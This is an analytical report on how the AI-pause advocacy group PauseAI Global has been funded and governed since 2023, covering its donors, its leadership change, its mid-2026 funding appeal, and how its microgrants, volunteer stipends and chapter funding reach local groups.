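# How PauseAI Global is funded and how it funds its local groups, from 2023

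## What is PauseAI Global, and who controls its money?

PauseAI Global is the international organisation at the centre of PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns to pause the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). Joep Meindertsma founded the movement in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Since February 2024, PauseAI Global has legally been a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI. It raises donations and grants, pays a small staff, and passes part of its money to volunteers and to PauseAI organisations in other countries.

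The movement's central demand, as PauseAI worded it in September 2025, is that governments sign a treaty pausing the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI dropped the word "temporary" from its previous wording because some readers took it as a forecast that the pause would be short, but said its position had not changed. The demand was still a treaty in November 2026, when the French chapter, Pause IA, called a march from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*).

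The call for a pause is also meant to build a wider movement. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI Global's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that the real product of its work is a large constituency of people who understand the catastrophic risks of AI and would support a range of policies against them. In his view, a movement needs one simple demand to unite around, and the pause serves that purpose. The 2026 policy plan in PauseAI's *Legal Information* also focuses on building support. Only one of its seven lines of action concerns policy research. The rest cover recruiting and training volunteers, informing the public, holding protests and social events, and giving money to projects with the same goals.

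### From a Discord server to a foundation

PauseAI started as a server on Discord, an online chat platform. Meindertsma had put a job on hold to work on it, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI said in a mid-2026 funding appeal that only a handful of people took part. Volunteers then recruited others online and held weekly calls. Some started groups in their own countries, often alone and with no experience of organising, and several of these grew into national chapters. By May 2024 PauseAI could coordinate protests in thirteen countries.

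The organisation later raised enough to hire two contractors, who helped to put on the first PauseCon, a training conference for volunteers, in London in June 2025. In September 2025 PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit working on risks from advanced technology, and advertised four paid positions: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French chapters. By its own count, PauseAI had just over 600 members at that point.

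Two national PauseAI organisations were legally established before the international one. An earlier version of PauseAI's *Legal information* lists the incorporation of PauseAI UK Ltd on 28 December 2023, the registration of PauseAI US on 24 January 2024, and the founding of Stichting PauseAI, the international foundation, on 13 February 2024. The movement therefore had no foundation to receive donations for its first nine months, and the foundation's first accounts don't include what supporters gave in that time unless someone transferred it later.

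### The foundation and its board

A stichting has no members or shareholders, so its board legally controls the money. As a rule, no general meeting can vote the directors out. PauseAI Global has three directors: Meindertsma (chair), Michiel van den Ingh (treasurer) and Otto Barten (secretary). They are unpaid but can claim back the costs of their duties. The 2026 policy plan also excludes them from the budget for staff and freelancers.

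Under that plan, the foundation gets its income from donations, grants and merchandise sales, and spends it on staff and freelancers, travel, event materials, marketing, and microgrants, which are PauseAI Global's one-off payments for volunteers' projects.

The foundation has ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for public-benefit charities, effective from its founding date. Donors who pay tax in the Netherlands can deduct their gifts, and the foundation pays no tax on these gifts. In return, it must serve the public interest, use its money for its stated purpose without seeking profit, and publish certain information about itself.

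In its policy plan for 2024 and 2025, PauseAI Global promised to save any excess funds for future activities. The stricter wording of the 2026 plan limits the foundation's capital to what it reasonably needs to continue its planned activities, and reserves any surplus for future non-profit work. This is close to the general Dutch rule for ANBI charities, which may not accumulate money without a purpose. The limit probably still allows a sensible reserve, since next year's salaries and conferences are planned activities too.

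### The change of leadership in December 2025

Until late 2025, volunteers played a large part in running the organisation. A leadership team of around twenty people set its direction, and a different subset attended each meeting. At the end of December 2025, PauseAI still described itself as a set of volunteer teams, each with its own leader, Discord channel and shared folder.

That month PauseAI Global appointed Fournes as CEO. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, Fournes is a former machine learning engineer who joined the movement in November 2023 and later directed the French chapter. Fournes did that work full-time and without pay for two years. Clémence Peyrot, previously a campaign manager at an animal advocacy organisation, took over in France. Meindertsma remained chair of the board, whose membership did not change.

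Under the new structure, three paid people make most decisions about money. PauseAI said in March 2026 that its executive team consists of Fournes, the organising director Irina Tavera and the communications director Jonathan Moody. The team sets strategy and allocates resources, and the CEO is responsible for the budget. The board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes, but stays out of daily operations.

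This seems slightly at odds with the legal page, where PauseAI Global states that the board manages the funds it receives. Most likely, the board is legally responsible for the money and sets yearly limits, while the executive team decides how to spend within them. The published description doesn't mention an amount above which the executive team must get the board's approval for a particular payment. The founder also chairs the board, which oversees the founder's successor. This is fairly common in small charities, but on a board of only three, one person's view can have a lot of influence.

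Volunteers can now advise on decisions but not vote on them. Experienced volunteers can join, by invitation, an advisory council that meets monthly. Its members may argue against a proposal, but they must accept the executive team's final decision. Volunteer teams still do much of the work on operations, onboarding and communications, with a paid staff member responsible for each area. The reform made it much clearer who is responsible for spending decisions, and it ended the old leadership team's share in them.

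PauseAI Global's current structure may not be permanent. Fournes told supporters in 2026 that the organization would return to a volunteer-driven structure if money was about to run out.

### What the centre provides and what chapters decide

PauseAI Global describes the movement as a federation. National chapters are country-level organisations, often with their own legal entity, website and social media accounts. They support local groups in their cities, organise national events, lobby their own politicians and speak to their own press. PauseAI Global says it provides digital infrastructure (such as the newsletter and the system for welcoming volunteers), coaching, flyers and other materials, an overall strategy, and some funding. It also encourages chapters to raise money for their own activities.

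Chapters vary widely in how much they depend on PauseAI Global. It pays the directors of chapters that it considers strategically important. Leaders of other chapters are volunteers or are paid by the chapter itself. By mid-2026 the French chapter had more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll, and PauseAI called it the first self-sustaining chapter. PauseAI Australia is a separate non-profit, and one of its founders, replying to the same appeal, credited PauseAI Global with providing advice and campaign material rather than money. Chapters have also helped PauseAI Global, as when PauseAI UK ran the London PauseCon on its behalf.

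These differences affect how to add up the movement's finances. A membership fee in Paris is income for the French chapter, not for Stichting PauseAI, even though both use the same name. When PauseAI Global pays a chapter director's salary, that is the foundation's spending, even if all of the work happens in one country.

Each chapter adopts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, which it may add to but not contradict. Within those limits, chapters decide nearly everything for themselves, but the executive team sets the themes of federation-wide campaigns after consulting the chapters, which then adapt them to local conditions. Important or national press requests go to the communications director.

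PauseAI Global's strongest means of control over a chapter is the PauseAI brand, which chapters use under a licence that it can revoke. In mid-2026 it was also bringing the shared tools, web domains and social media channels under its own control so that it could withdraw those too, but it had not finished. PauseAI defended this as a way to grow quickly without local groups drifting from the movement's core values, and said that it did not want to micromanage them. A chapter that lost its licence would lose its public identity and perhaps its website, but would presumably keep its money if it had its own legal entity and bank account.

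### Why PauseAI US is separate

PauseAI US is a California non-profit corporation with its own leadership, donors and tax filings, so its income and spending are not part of PauseAI Global's accounts. Holly Elmore is its founder and executive director (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she told prospective donors that it was a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs and asked for support for it alone. The two organisations are still easy to confuse. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI — annual-revenue*, an automatically compiled entry, lists revenue of $288,319 for 2024 under the heading "PauseAI", and only the accompanying note makes clear that this is the American organisation's revenue, not the Dutch foundation's.

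The two organisations were once closer than their accounts suggest. As late as February 2026, PauseAI listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters. In early September 2026, Fournes emailed supporters to say that PauseAI Global no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. A recipient posted the email on the discussion forum LessWrong under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI Global said it objected to attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Several commenters welcomed the break but thought this was a poor reason for it, arguing that judging someone's character is not a form of violence.

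The announcement did not resolve the problem of the shared name. One commenter wrote that they would probably rename PauseAI Global to distinguish it from PauseAI US. Even people inside the movement have confused the two, and donors could do the same. *Best way to start a local group* was written by someone who had volunteered for PauseAI before, applied to start a chapter and only later realised that the application had gone to PauseAI US.

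### What the foundation must publish

ANBI charities must publish key information online, including their purpose, policy plan, board members, pay policy, activities and finances. PauseAI Global's legal page covers most of this but has a large gap in its financial information. For activities, it refers readers to the organization's lists of protests and media appearances.

The foundation chose a long first financial year, from 13 February 2024 to 31 December 2025, so it did not have to report separate figures for 2024. PauseAI promised an annual report within six months of the end of that period, by 30 June 2026, which is also the deadline under Dutch rules. In May 2026 its legal page still listed the report as forthcoming. Web searches in December 2026, more than five months after the deadline, did not find it. PauseAI Global may have published the report somewhere that search engines do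 not reach, so the searches do not prove that it broke the rules.

The standard Dutch form for charities asks for a balance sheet and a statement of income and expenditure. Centre for Future Generations' *2025 Stichting CFG ANBI form EN*, the return of another Dutch foundation, has separate lines for spending on information and awareness, research, training, and lobbying. A report with comparable figures for Stichting PauseAI would show how much it held at the end of 2025 and roughly what kinds of work it had paid for. Without those figures, the evidence on its income and spending comes mainly from its own web pages, newsletters and funding appeals. These cover different periods, and round numbers in appeals are no substitute for accounts. If the report appears, its figures should replace the ones from these sources.

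Even then, it would contain almost nothing about how the organisation works now, because Fournes took over in the last month of the first financial year and the three-person executive has done nearly all of its spending since. If the second financial year follows the calendar year, the accounts for that spending are not due until the middle of 2027.

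## Who has paid for PauseAI Global, and how long did the money last?

PauseAI Global had received about €715,000 by 2 December 2025, according to the donor list on its website. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave about 59% of it. In June 2026 PauseAI Global told supporters that its money would run out in October. A gift soon afterwards extended its funding until about December.

### The donor list

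This list is the best public evidence of the foundation's income because there is no annual report to go by. The last group of donors in the table is the 13 listed entries minus those in the other groups.

| Donor | Amount | Share of listed gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | €422,961 | 58.9% |
| Greg Colbourn | €95,000 | 13.2% |
| Conjointly | €83,000 | 11.6% |
| Lightspeed Grants, through Colbourn | €27,528 | 3.8% |
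| Lightspeed Grants, directly | €18,410 | 2.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | €9,463 | 1.3% |
| Other listed donors, including anonymous individuals | €61,815 | 8.6% |
| All 13 entries | €718,177 | 100% |

Colbourn is a private donor who has urged other wealthy people to fund campaigns for a pause. Conjointly is a company that makes market research software. Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both fund projects on long-term risks to humanity.

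The 13 entries add up to €3,177 more than the total that PauseAI Global gives. The difference is under half a percent, and PauseAI may not have updated the total after the latest gift. But the €715,000 leaves no room for many small donations beyond the listed ones, so PauseAI either included these in one of the 13 entries or left them out. The top three donors provided 84% of the listed money.

Individuals provided about 80% of PauseAI Global's funding, according to *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, PauseAI's 2024 appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, which predates Colbourn's large gift that November. On the December 2025 list, individuals account for at most 22%, counting every donor in the table's last group as a person. Treating Conjointly's money as a personal gift from its owner would raise the figure to about a third. The 80% figure may well have been right in 2024, but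 it was no longer accurate once the FLI grant arrived, because that grant was larger than all the other listed gifts combined.

### Running on volunteers and one large gift

PauseAI needed little money for its first two years because almost nobody was paid. In an early announcement on Discord, it offered €10,000 from its Lightspeed grant for volunteers' projects, and a donor with the username Greg_C, almost certainly Colbourn, offered another €10,000. Google also gave PauseAI up to $10,000 a month in free advertising, as it does for many charities. The advertising helped PauseAI reach people online, but PauseAI could not use this support to pay salaries.

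By 23 November 2024, PauseAI reported having around €90,000 in the bank. It isn't clear whether this included Colbourn's gift from the same month.

Colbourn made that gift through the Manifund appeal, in which PauseAI sought €42,000 to give 20 local organisers a volunteer stipend for a year. PauseAI planned to spend anything above that on staff for PauseAI Global. Colbourn gave $90,000, less the site's fees, which was about twice the goal. Colbourn described the gift as general funding and gave the same amount to PauseAI US. Since $90,000 was worth only about €85,000 at the time, the €95,000 on the donor list probably includes other gifts.

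In the comments, Colbourn wrote that there was no point in being rich when the world ends, and encouraged others with a net worth of at least seven figures to give similar amounts. Colbourn was disappointed that the big AI safety funders still spent overwhelmingly on technical research, which Colbourn thought would not succeed in time. Smaller donors on the same page were more cautious. Michael Dickens thought it was too early to say whether PauseAI was doing a good job, but considered it a good bet because so few others did public advocacy. Michaël Trazzi gave a small amount to signal support, and noted that PauseAI had held few protests in 2024 and apparently none with a hundred people in one place.

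Around this time, PauseAI also published a plan for different levels of funding. With no new money, it would hire an organising director and spend the rest of its budget on volunteers' projects. With €200,000, it would add a social media director, a video creator and a web designer. With €600,000, it could afford directors for campaigns, press and policy. It planned to find people to lead national and local chapters and give them more funding only with €1.2 million or more.

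### The FLI grant

PauseAI announced the grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in September 2025 without giving an amount or any conditions. The figure of €422,961 comes from PauseAI's donor list, and there is no matching figure from FLI. FLI's *2025 Grants* describes only some of the grants it made that year, and none of the descriptions fits PauseAI Global. This doesn't cast much doubt on the amount, since PauseAI had no obvious reason to overstate it.

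Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), a grant page dated 12 May 2026, lists a separate $200,000 grant to the American organisation, with Holly Elmore as the person responsible. A donor who searched FLI's website for "PauseAI" could easily mistake this for the grant that PauseAI Global had announced eight months earlier.

The grant to PauseAI Global falls between the second and third levels of the old funding plan, but PauseAI did not use the new money as planned. Two of the four jobs it advertised in September 2025 were for leaders of the British and French chapters, roles the plan had reserved for a budget of €1.2 million. PauseAI seems to have decided that paid organisers in important countries were more valuable than central press and video staff.

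This also gave PauseAI Global new regular costs. An organisation with salaries has to find the same money again every year, while a volunteer group with €90,000 in the bank can continue almost indefinitely without new income. PauseAI's lowest scenario in 2024 required no new funding, but by mid-2026 its lowest budget was $300,000 a year.

PauseAI put FLI's total spending in 2024 at $17 million, so the grant of a little under $500,000 was equal to about 3% of a year's spending. FLI could stop giving with little effect on its own budget, but PauseAI Global would lose its main source of income.

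### Could small donors replace it?

In December 2025, PauseAI Global ran an appeal called PauseAI's Little Helpers. It asked for €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers a stipend throughout 2026, and promised to spend any surplus on microgrants. PauseAI introduced some of the volunteers in daily videos, and several donors promised to match other donations up to the target.

By 18 January 2026, PauseAI's donation page showed €10,607.84 from 46 donations, an average of about €231 each and about half of the goal. If that total left out matching gifts and the matching donors paid in full, the appeal raised about €21,200, just above its goal. The total may also have left out larger gifts, which PauseAI asked people to send by bank transfer.

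The €10,608 would cover about two weeks of the $300,000 budget, and the doubled amount would cover about a month. PauseAI Global would need around 40 appeals with the same counted total to equal the FLI grant.

One Christmas appeal is limited evidence of what supporters would give, because PauseAI asked for money for stipends, not to save the organisation, and set a low target. The French chapter's example suggests that regular fees can support a national organisation. But those fees stay in France, so successful chapters don't automatically solve PauseAI Global's funding problem. They may even compete with it for the same supporters.

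### The appeal of mid-2026

In June 2026, about nine months after announcing the FLI grant, PauseAI Global said publicly that it had enough money to operate for four more months.

Some of the effects came before October. PauseAI Global had been paying all of PauseAI UK's costs, and the chapter's director, Joseph Miller, wrote that it could do so only until the end of June. PauseAI UK had no money of its own to keep operating after that.

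The June appeal included three possible budgets. One, which PauseAI called "survival", was $300,000 a year. It would let PauseAI Global keep its executive team and hold two PauseCons without expanding them. The appeal did not mention any money for chapters at this level, so PauseAI Global might have little to pass on to them.

About $1 million a year would pay for an operations director, a policy director, a fundraising director and two more regional organisers. It would also pay for larger PauseCons, support for existing chapters and start-up money for new ones, especially in Asia. The fundraising director's job would be to make sure PauseAI Global was never again "one grant away from closing".

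Policy director was also one of the four jobs PauseAI had advertised in September 2025. Nine months later, PauseAI was still planning to hire one, so it had either not filled the job or not kept it filled.

With about $3.5 million a year, PauseAI Global would have five new regional organisers instead of two, senior public affairs staff in places such as the UK and the EU, a content team and a chief of staff. It would also run paid campaigns for the first time and increase its funding for chapters roughly tenfold.

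These would be large increases for PauseAI, which said it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023. Under the middle budget, it would spend more in one year than in the previous three. Fournes, the chief executive, was more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times the resources. But Fournes was asking for money when giving that estimate, and PauseAI has no record of managing a budget this large. The smaller increases are more plausible because they would mostly pay for more people to do work that PauseAI already does.

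The $600,000 figure also seems inconsistent with the donor list. By December 2025, PauseAI Global had received about €715,000 (more than $800,000 at the exchange rate of the time). Six months later, it gave its total budget since 2023 as "less than $600k" and said it had four months of money left. PauseAI has not publicly explained the discrepancy, and only proper accounts can resolve it. Until then, the lower figure is a weak basis for claims about how much PauseAI achieves per dollar.

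### Why some donors held back

The appeal drew many comments on LessWrong, several from people considering a donation. One commenter thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated because PauseAI Global does not operate in the United States or China, where companies develop nearly all frontier AI. This commenter guessed that persuading American policymakers was three times more likely to lead to a treaty than persuading Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number.

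Volunteers from PauseAI Australia replied that other countries have influence too. One argued that other governments could propose terms that neither the United States nor China would see as giving in to the other. This is a reasonable argument for some work outside those two countries, but it doesn't really answer a donor who has limited money and could fund advocacy in the United States instead.

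Another commenter refused to give PauseAI Global any money as long as it shared its name with PauseAI US and did not describe the two organisations' early links more fully. About three months later, PauseAI Global withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, which may have partly met this objection, but it kept the name.

A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, thought that PauseAI was well worth funding and that its closure would be a loss. They later suggested that its biggest problem was a low reputation, since many people agree with a pause but the Future of Life Institute had won far more support for a similar statement. PauseAI replied that it had less reach because it had much less money. It also said that some prominent experts, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, deliberately keep their distance from its advocacy to protect a middle position. If so, more money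 would solve only part of the problem.

### What happened after October 2026

When asked what would happen to chapters and projects, PauseAI Global said it had just heard of a significant donation that should add two months to its runway. It didn't name the donor or the amount. Two months of the survival budget cost $50,000, so the gift was probably at least that large. PauseAI was confident that it would find enough money in time.

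With the extension, the money would run out in about December 2026 instead of October. Searches in early December found no announcement that PauseAI Global had closed, laid off its staff or received another major grant. The organization may have raised enough in smaller gifts, cut its costs or not reported what happened.

The movement was still active in November. Boero reported that the French chapter had called its Paris march for the 14th. That chapter has its own income, so the march is not evidence that PauseAI Global had found new money. A director of PauseAI Australia had also said that the Australian volunteers would carry on if the global organisation stopped for a time. PauseAI Global could therefore run out of money without the movement disappearing, although newer chapters that depend on its help would find it harder to continue.

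In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026), who founded another grassroots group, wrote that such groups were still "very underfunded" at the end of November compared with the rest of AI safety, and that more money would be useful within weeks rather than months. Gates also warned that shortages can make organisations too cautious to act on their plans. This is an advocate's view of the whole field, and it doesn't show how much money PauseAI Global had left.

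### Rich funders and anonymous gifts

Critics have accused groups like PauseAI of being fronts for a few wealthy people. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, argued in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, who traced much of the money behind hundreds of AI-risk groups to a small circle of donors. They included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. The charge was about the field in general, but readers can use PauseAI's donor list to check how well it fits PauseAI Global.

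The Future of Life Institute (FLI), Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together account for about two-thirds of the listed money. FLI says Buterin is its largest donor by far. Tallinn has been on FLI's board since it was founded, and he has been the main funder of both Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. PauseAI Global is a grassroots movement in the sense that volunteers do most of the work, but ordinary supporters have not paid for most of its budget.

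These donations don't show that the funders created or control the movement. PauseAI had been protesting and demanding a pause for two years before it announced the FLI grant. It also published the names of its largest donors and the amounts they gave, which a front group would be unlikely to do. FLI says that it takes no money from Big Tech or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and that its donors, apart from Tallinn, do not influence its positions. But that concerns only FLI's own independence, and the grant could still make PauseAI reluctant to disagree with FLI in public.

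The anonymous gifts are harder to judge, but those on the December 2025 list came to at most €61,815, less than 9% of the total, so they were too small to support the organisation on their own.

Anonymity could become more important as chapters raise their own money. PauseAI UK has published a policy on donors whose names it knows but does not publish. The group acknowledges that outsiders might suspect such a donor of using the campaign for private gain, for example by betting that AI companies' shares will fall or by paying for protests against a competitor. Donors may also have good reasons for privacy. Some work at AI companies and fear retaliation.

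PauseAI UK's board checks donors and must approve donations before the chapter accepts them. Anyone who gives more than £1,000 must provide a name, an email address and a country of residence. For gifts above £10,000, the chapter also asks where the money came from, whether the donor is acting for someone else and whether the donor has major financial interests in AI. Such interests don't automatically rule out a gift, but the donor may not attach conditions, and the chapter will return the money if the donor tries to influence its strategy. It applies similar checks to advisers who recommend grants to wealthy donors.

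These checks are sensible, but they depend on trusting the board. Its four members include Miller, who runs the chapter and needs the money, and Meindertsma, who also chairs PauseAI Global's board. They may well be honest and careful, but a sceptic of PauseAI has no independent way to confirm the board's findings.

Miller would prefer to publish every donation, but wrote that a large share of the funding now available to PauseAI UK comes from donors who insist on public anonymity. PauseAI Global used to fund the chapter, and it disclosed its main sources of money. If anonymous donors take over those costs, the public will know less about who pays for PauseAI's work in Britain than it did when FLI's grant covered much of the movement's budget.

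## How do microgrants and other payments reach local groups?

PauseAI lists microgrants, volunteer stipends and funding for chapters as separate uses of its donations. A microgrant is typically under €2,000 and a stipend comes to €2,100 over a full year, while PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year. The payments that reach local groups are mostly microgrants and stipends, because chapter funding goes to the national organisations that support them.

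### A microgrant from application to report

Under the rules on PauseAI's website in May 2026, a microgrant pays for one project with defined deliverables and a clear end date. Suggested projects include renting a venue, making a video, drafting a policy, running a survey and writing an opinion piece for a national newspaper. A volunteer could also use the money to set up a new organisation with the same goals.

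Microgrant applicants must already have joined through PauseAI Global's web form and signed its volunteer agreement. PauseAI prefers people who have contributed before. Chapters can apply too, but they must first sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement about what each side will do. The microgrant rules don't give its terms.

The applicant fills in a form, and someone may call to clear up questions. The organising director and the CEO make the final decision, and the applicant should hear within a month. Recipients must sign a grant letter before they get any money. The letter records the purpose, amount, deliverables and timeline. PauseAI Global usually pays in advance, but the letter can provide for reimbursement on receipts instead. Recipients have to work out and pay any tax themselves.

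The recipient must send a brief report and any relevant receipts within a month of finishing the project. Anyone who fails to complete and report a first project can't get a second microgrant. The published rules list no other penalty and don't mention returning unspent or misspent money, though the grant letter may cover this.

### An imagined protest

Suppose a volunteer in Porto wants €600 for a protest outside a technology conference on 25 April. The budget is €250 for a sound system, €200 for placards and flyers, and €150 for food at a meeting afterwards. The volunteer joined through the web form in January and applies on 1 March, so PauseAI Global should answer by 1 April. If it approves the grant, the volunteer signs the grant letter, receives the €600 and has about three weeks to buy everything. The report and receipts are due by 25 May.

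This works well for an event with a known date, but less well when a company releases a worrying new model without warning and a volunteer wants to protest within days. Approval can take up to a month. Two people who like an idea could approve it in an afternoon, but the volunteer can't count on that, and would probably have to buy the placards themselves and hope to be reimbursed.

Suppose the conference organisers cancel in mid-April, after the volunteer has paid for the flyers. Under a strict reading of the published rules, the volunteer has not completed the deliverables and can't receive another microgrant. A sensible organising director would surely agree to a different protest instead, though the rules don't provide for this.

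### How the rules became stricter

PauseAI announced its first microgrants on Discord, funded by a starting pot of €20,000 from Lightspeed Grants and Greg Colbourn. The thread's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, dates the announcement to 6 March 2024, about three weeks after Stichting PauseAI was founded.

| | March 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size | Under €1,000 | Under €2,000 |
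| Application | Public post in a Discord forum | Form on the website |
| Conditions for applicants | None stated | Web form and volunteer agreement; memorandum for chapters |
| Decision | Microgrants team, no stated deadline | Organising director and CEO, within a month |
| Written agreement | None mentioned | Grant letter |
| Payment | Normally after the work | Normally in advance |
| Final report | None mentioned | Within a month, with any relevant receipts |

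Most of the changes add conditions, but the payment rule became more generous. In 2024 volunteers normally had to finish the work before being paid, and might have had to pay for a venue in the meantime. This was odd for a programme offered to people who couldn't afford to work for free. PauseAI Global now takes the risk that someone will accept the money and not do the work, and uses the paperwork to protect itself. That seems a fair exchange for grants this small.

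The purpose of microgrants also narrowed. In 2024 PauseAI presented them partly as income for people working part-time on projects, and its examples included a fee for organising an event. The 2026 rules exclude ongoing work, for which PauseAI suggests a stipend or possibly a contract.

Applications became less visible too. The original process let other Discord members read a proposal and offer help or criticism, whereas a web form goes only to the people who run the programme. Volunteers were still using the forum in October 2025, when *Pause AI Day* proposed a day of action with its own website and brand and tagged the microgrants team. It is not publicly known whether PauseAI Global paid for any of this.

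### How much money has gone out?

The only published total for microgrants is "more than €40,000". PauseAI had published this figure by 23 November 2024 and still had it on its website in June 2026. The rest of the page was also out of date, with the same 2,000 Discord members and €90,000 in the bank as in 2024. Probably nobody had updated the page, so the unchanged total is not good evidence that the grants stopped.

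If the programme began with the March 2024 announcement, PauseAI gave or promised about €4,700 a month over the programme's first eight and a half months, for a total of twice the starting pot. If each grant was under €1,000, that total means more than 40 grants. If PauseAI had already raised the usual limit to €2,000 by then, the minimum would be about 20.

By November 2024, PauseAI Global had awarded €40,000 in microgrants, about 14% of the roughly €295,000 it received in listed gifts other than the much later FLI grant. The true share at that time was probably higher, since some of the other gifts may also have come later. Including the FLI grant, PauseAI Global had received €715,000 by December 2025, and €40,000 is about 6% of that. It would have needed to award nearly €60,000 more in microgrants to keep giving away 14% of its income after the FLI grant, and it is unknown whether it did.

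PauseAI doesn't appear to have published a list of funded projects, so it is hard to name one with confidence. The closest example is the launch of the French chapter, organised by Maxime Fournes, which PauseAI cites in its guide for new national groups. PauseAI advises these groups to rent a good venue a few months ahead, invite speakers and journalists, and have PauseAI reimburse the costs. The guide doesn't give the cost of the French launch or confirm that a microgrant paid for it.

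### Stipends for regular volunteers

Someone who organises events every month can apply for a volunteer stipend instead. It pays €175 a month for an average of eight hours' work a week, or about €5 an hour. The stipend also has to cover expenses, so a volunteer who spends €50 a month on train fares and flyers keeps about €3.60 an hour.

PauseAI said in its 2024 Manifund appeal that €2,100 a year was the most it could pay a volunteer tax-free under Dutch law. The amount is therefore based on a tax rule, not an estimate of what organisers need. Recipients outside the Netherlands may still owe tax at home.

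When PauseAI raised money for stipends in December 2025, it argued that €175 a month could turn someone with a few spare weekend hours into a chapter leader. For eight hours of work a week, that is about €5 an hour. Almost any job in western Europe pays more, so the claim seems optimistic for anyone who would have to give up paid work. The stipend could matter more to a student or to someone in a country with low wages. It can also keep people who already volunteer eight hours a week from losing money by doing so.

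Supervision has become closer, as it has for microgrants. In 2024 PauseAI expected each recipient to host at least six events a year, three of them protests, flyering sessions, letter-writing workshops or similar. In April 2026 PauseAI still told applicants to copy a standard agreement and email it to Joep Meindertsma. In May 2026 it set out new rules on a test version of its website. Under these rules, applicants would instead fill in a form, and the global leadership team would decide within a month.

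Under these new rules, a stipend lasts for six months, and the volunteer meets the organising director or the director of their national chapter every month to discuss progress. PauseAI Global can end the payments if the volunteer breaks the agreement. US citizens and residents can't apply, because PauseAI US manages its volunteers separately.

A target of six events is easier to check than a monthly conversation, but an organiser can meet it with six badly attended meetings, which a good supervisor would notice. The six-month term limits PauseAI Global's commitment to €1,050 per person, which makes sense for an organisation with only a few months of money left, but it gives volunteers less security.

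The stipend and microgrant rules may also conflict. PauseAI says it can't legally reimburse any costs beyond the stipend, and it advises people planning a large one-off event to apply for a microgrant instead. It doesn't explain whether someone who already has a stipend can also get a microgrant for a protest. This could be a common problem, because in a small group the person with the stipend often organises the protests too. The easiest solution might be for another member to apply.

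### Paying for a whole chapter

PauseAI originally gave chapter funding a low priority. Its November 2024 plan would have expanded microgrants with €100,000 of new money, but would have started financing chapters only with €500,000. A later version included some funding for new national and local groups even without new donations. When the FLI grant arrived, it was less than €500,000, but PauseAI still advertised for paid leaders of the British and French chapters.

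PauseAI Global covered PauseAI UK's costs, about £100,000 a year, until mid-2026. That amount would pay for more than 50 stipends, or more than 50 microgrants of €2,000. It is also over 40% of PauseAI Global's $300,000 survival budget, which could hardly have covered PauseAI UK as well.

PauseAI UK was poorly prepared to replace this income, its main source of money, because it had operated as a division of PauseAI Global and had not asked for donations of its own. It had to learn fundraising as the income was ending. PauseAI Global now gives new chapters some initial funding and expects them to raise their own money.

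By July 2026, PauseAI UK had raised around £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members of its community. At that rate, donations would cover almost 80% of its usual costs. Giving may slow, though, because an appeal from an organisation about to run out of money can bring in one-off gifts.

The chapter said it had about three months of runway at its minimum level of spending. At its usual rate, £13,000 would last less than seven weeks, so the chapter must have had other money or been able to cut its costs sharply. It planned to use new donations for salaries and core expenses. Counting from July, its runway would end around October, when PauseAI Global had originally expected to run out of money itself.

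PauseAI France has gone furthest towards independence, but fees from its hundred or so paying members probably don't cover all its costs. If one employee cost €40,000 a year, a hundred members would each have to pay €400 a year to cover that job. The chapter most likely also has larger donors, or members who give far more than an ordinary fee.

The French example is also hard to copy. Fournes spent most of two years building the chapter without pay. Few people can afford to do this, and neither a microgrant nor a stipend would replace a salary for two years. It is unclear how much PauseAI Global spent on the French chapter before the chapter could support itself.

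Other chapters have managed with almost no money. PauseAI Australia received no grants until 2026, when it got US$5,000 through the funding sites grantmaking.ai and Manifund. Before that, one volunteer had been giving AU$100 a week since January, one of the directors had put in a thousand dollars, and the others paid their own costs. The weekly gift is worth more than a stipend. Ten regular volunteers together worked about 45 hours a week, which would cost PauseAI Global nearly €1,000 a month at the stipend rate.

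The chapter asked for the US$5,000 to send two volunteers to a PauseCon in London, and later reduced the request to about US$3,000 for one volunteer. In return, it promised to hold a training session for all Australian volunteers within four weeks and to book at least ten meetings with members of parliament within six months. The project is limited in scope and has clear deliverables, much like the projects that microgrants fund, but even the reduced cost is above the usual limit. It isn't known whether the chapter applied to PauseAI Global.

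Much of a chapter's work takes only time. In a comment on PauseAI's mid-2026 appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an Australian maths teacher described emailing and sometimes meeting politicians, with no connections, technical skills or capital. The teacher thought this was changing how some politicians think about extinction risk, though far too slowly. Money matters more when a group needs to travel, rent a large venue or have someone available during working hours.

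### What central control gains and costs

In its 2024 appeal, PauseAI said that the local organisers it funded might lose initiative and do less if it controlled them too tightly, but that some might misrepresent the risks of AI and turn people against the cause if it vetted them too little. It has since moved towards tighter control. It warns applicants for microgrants and stipends that it may not spread the money evenly across regions or chapters.

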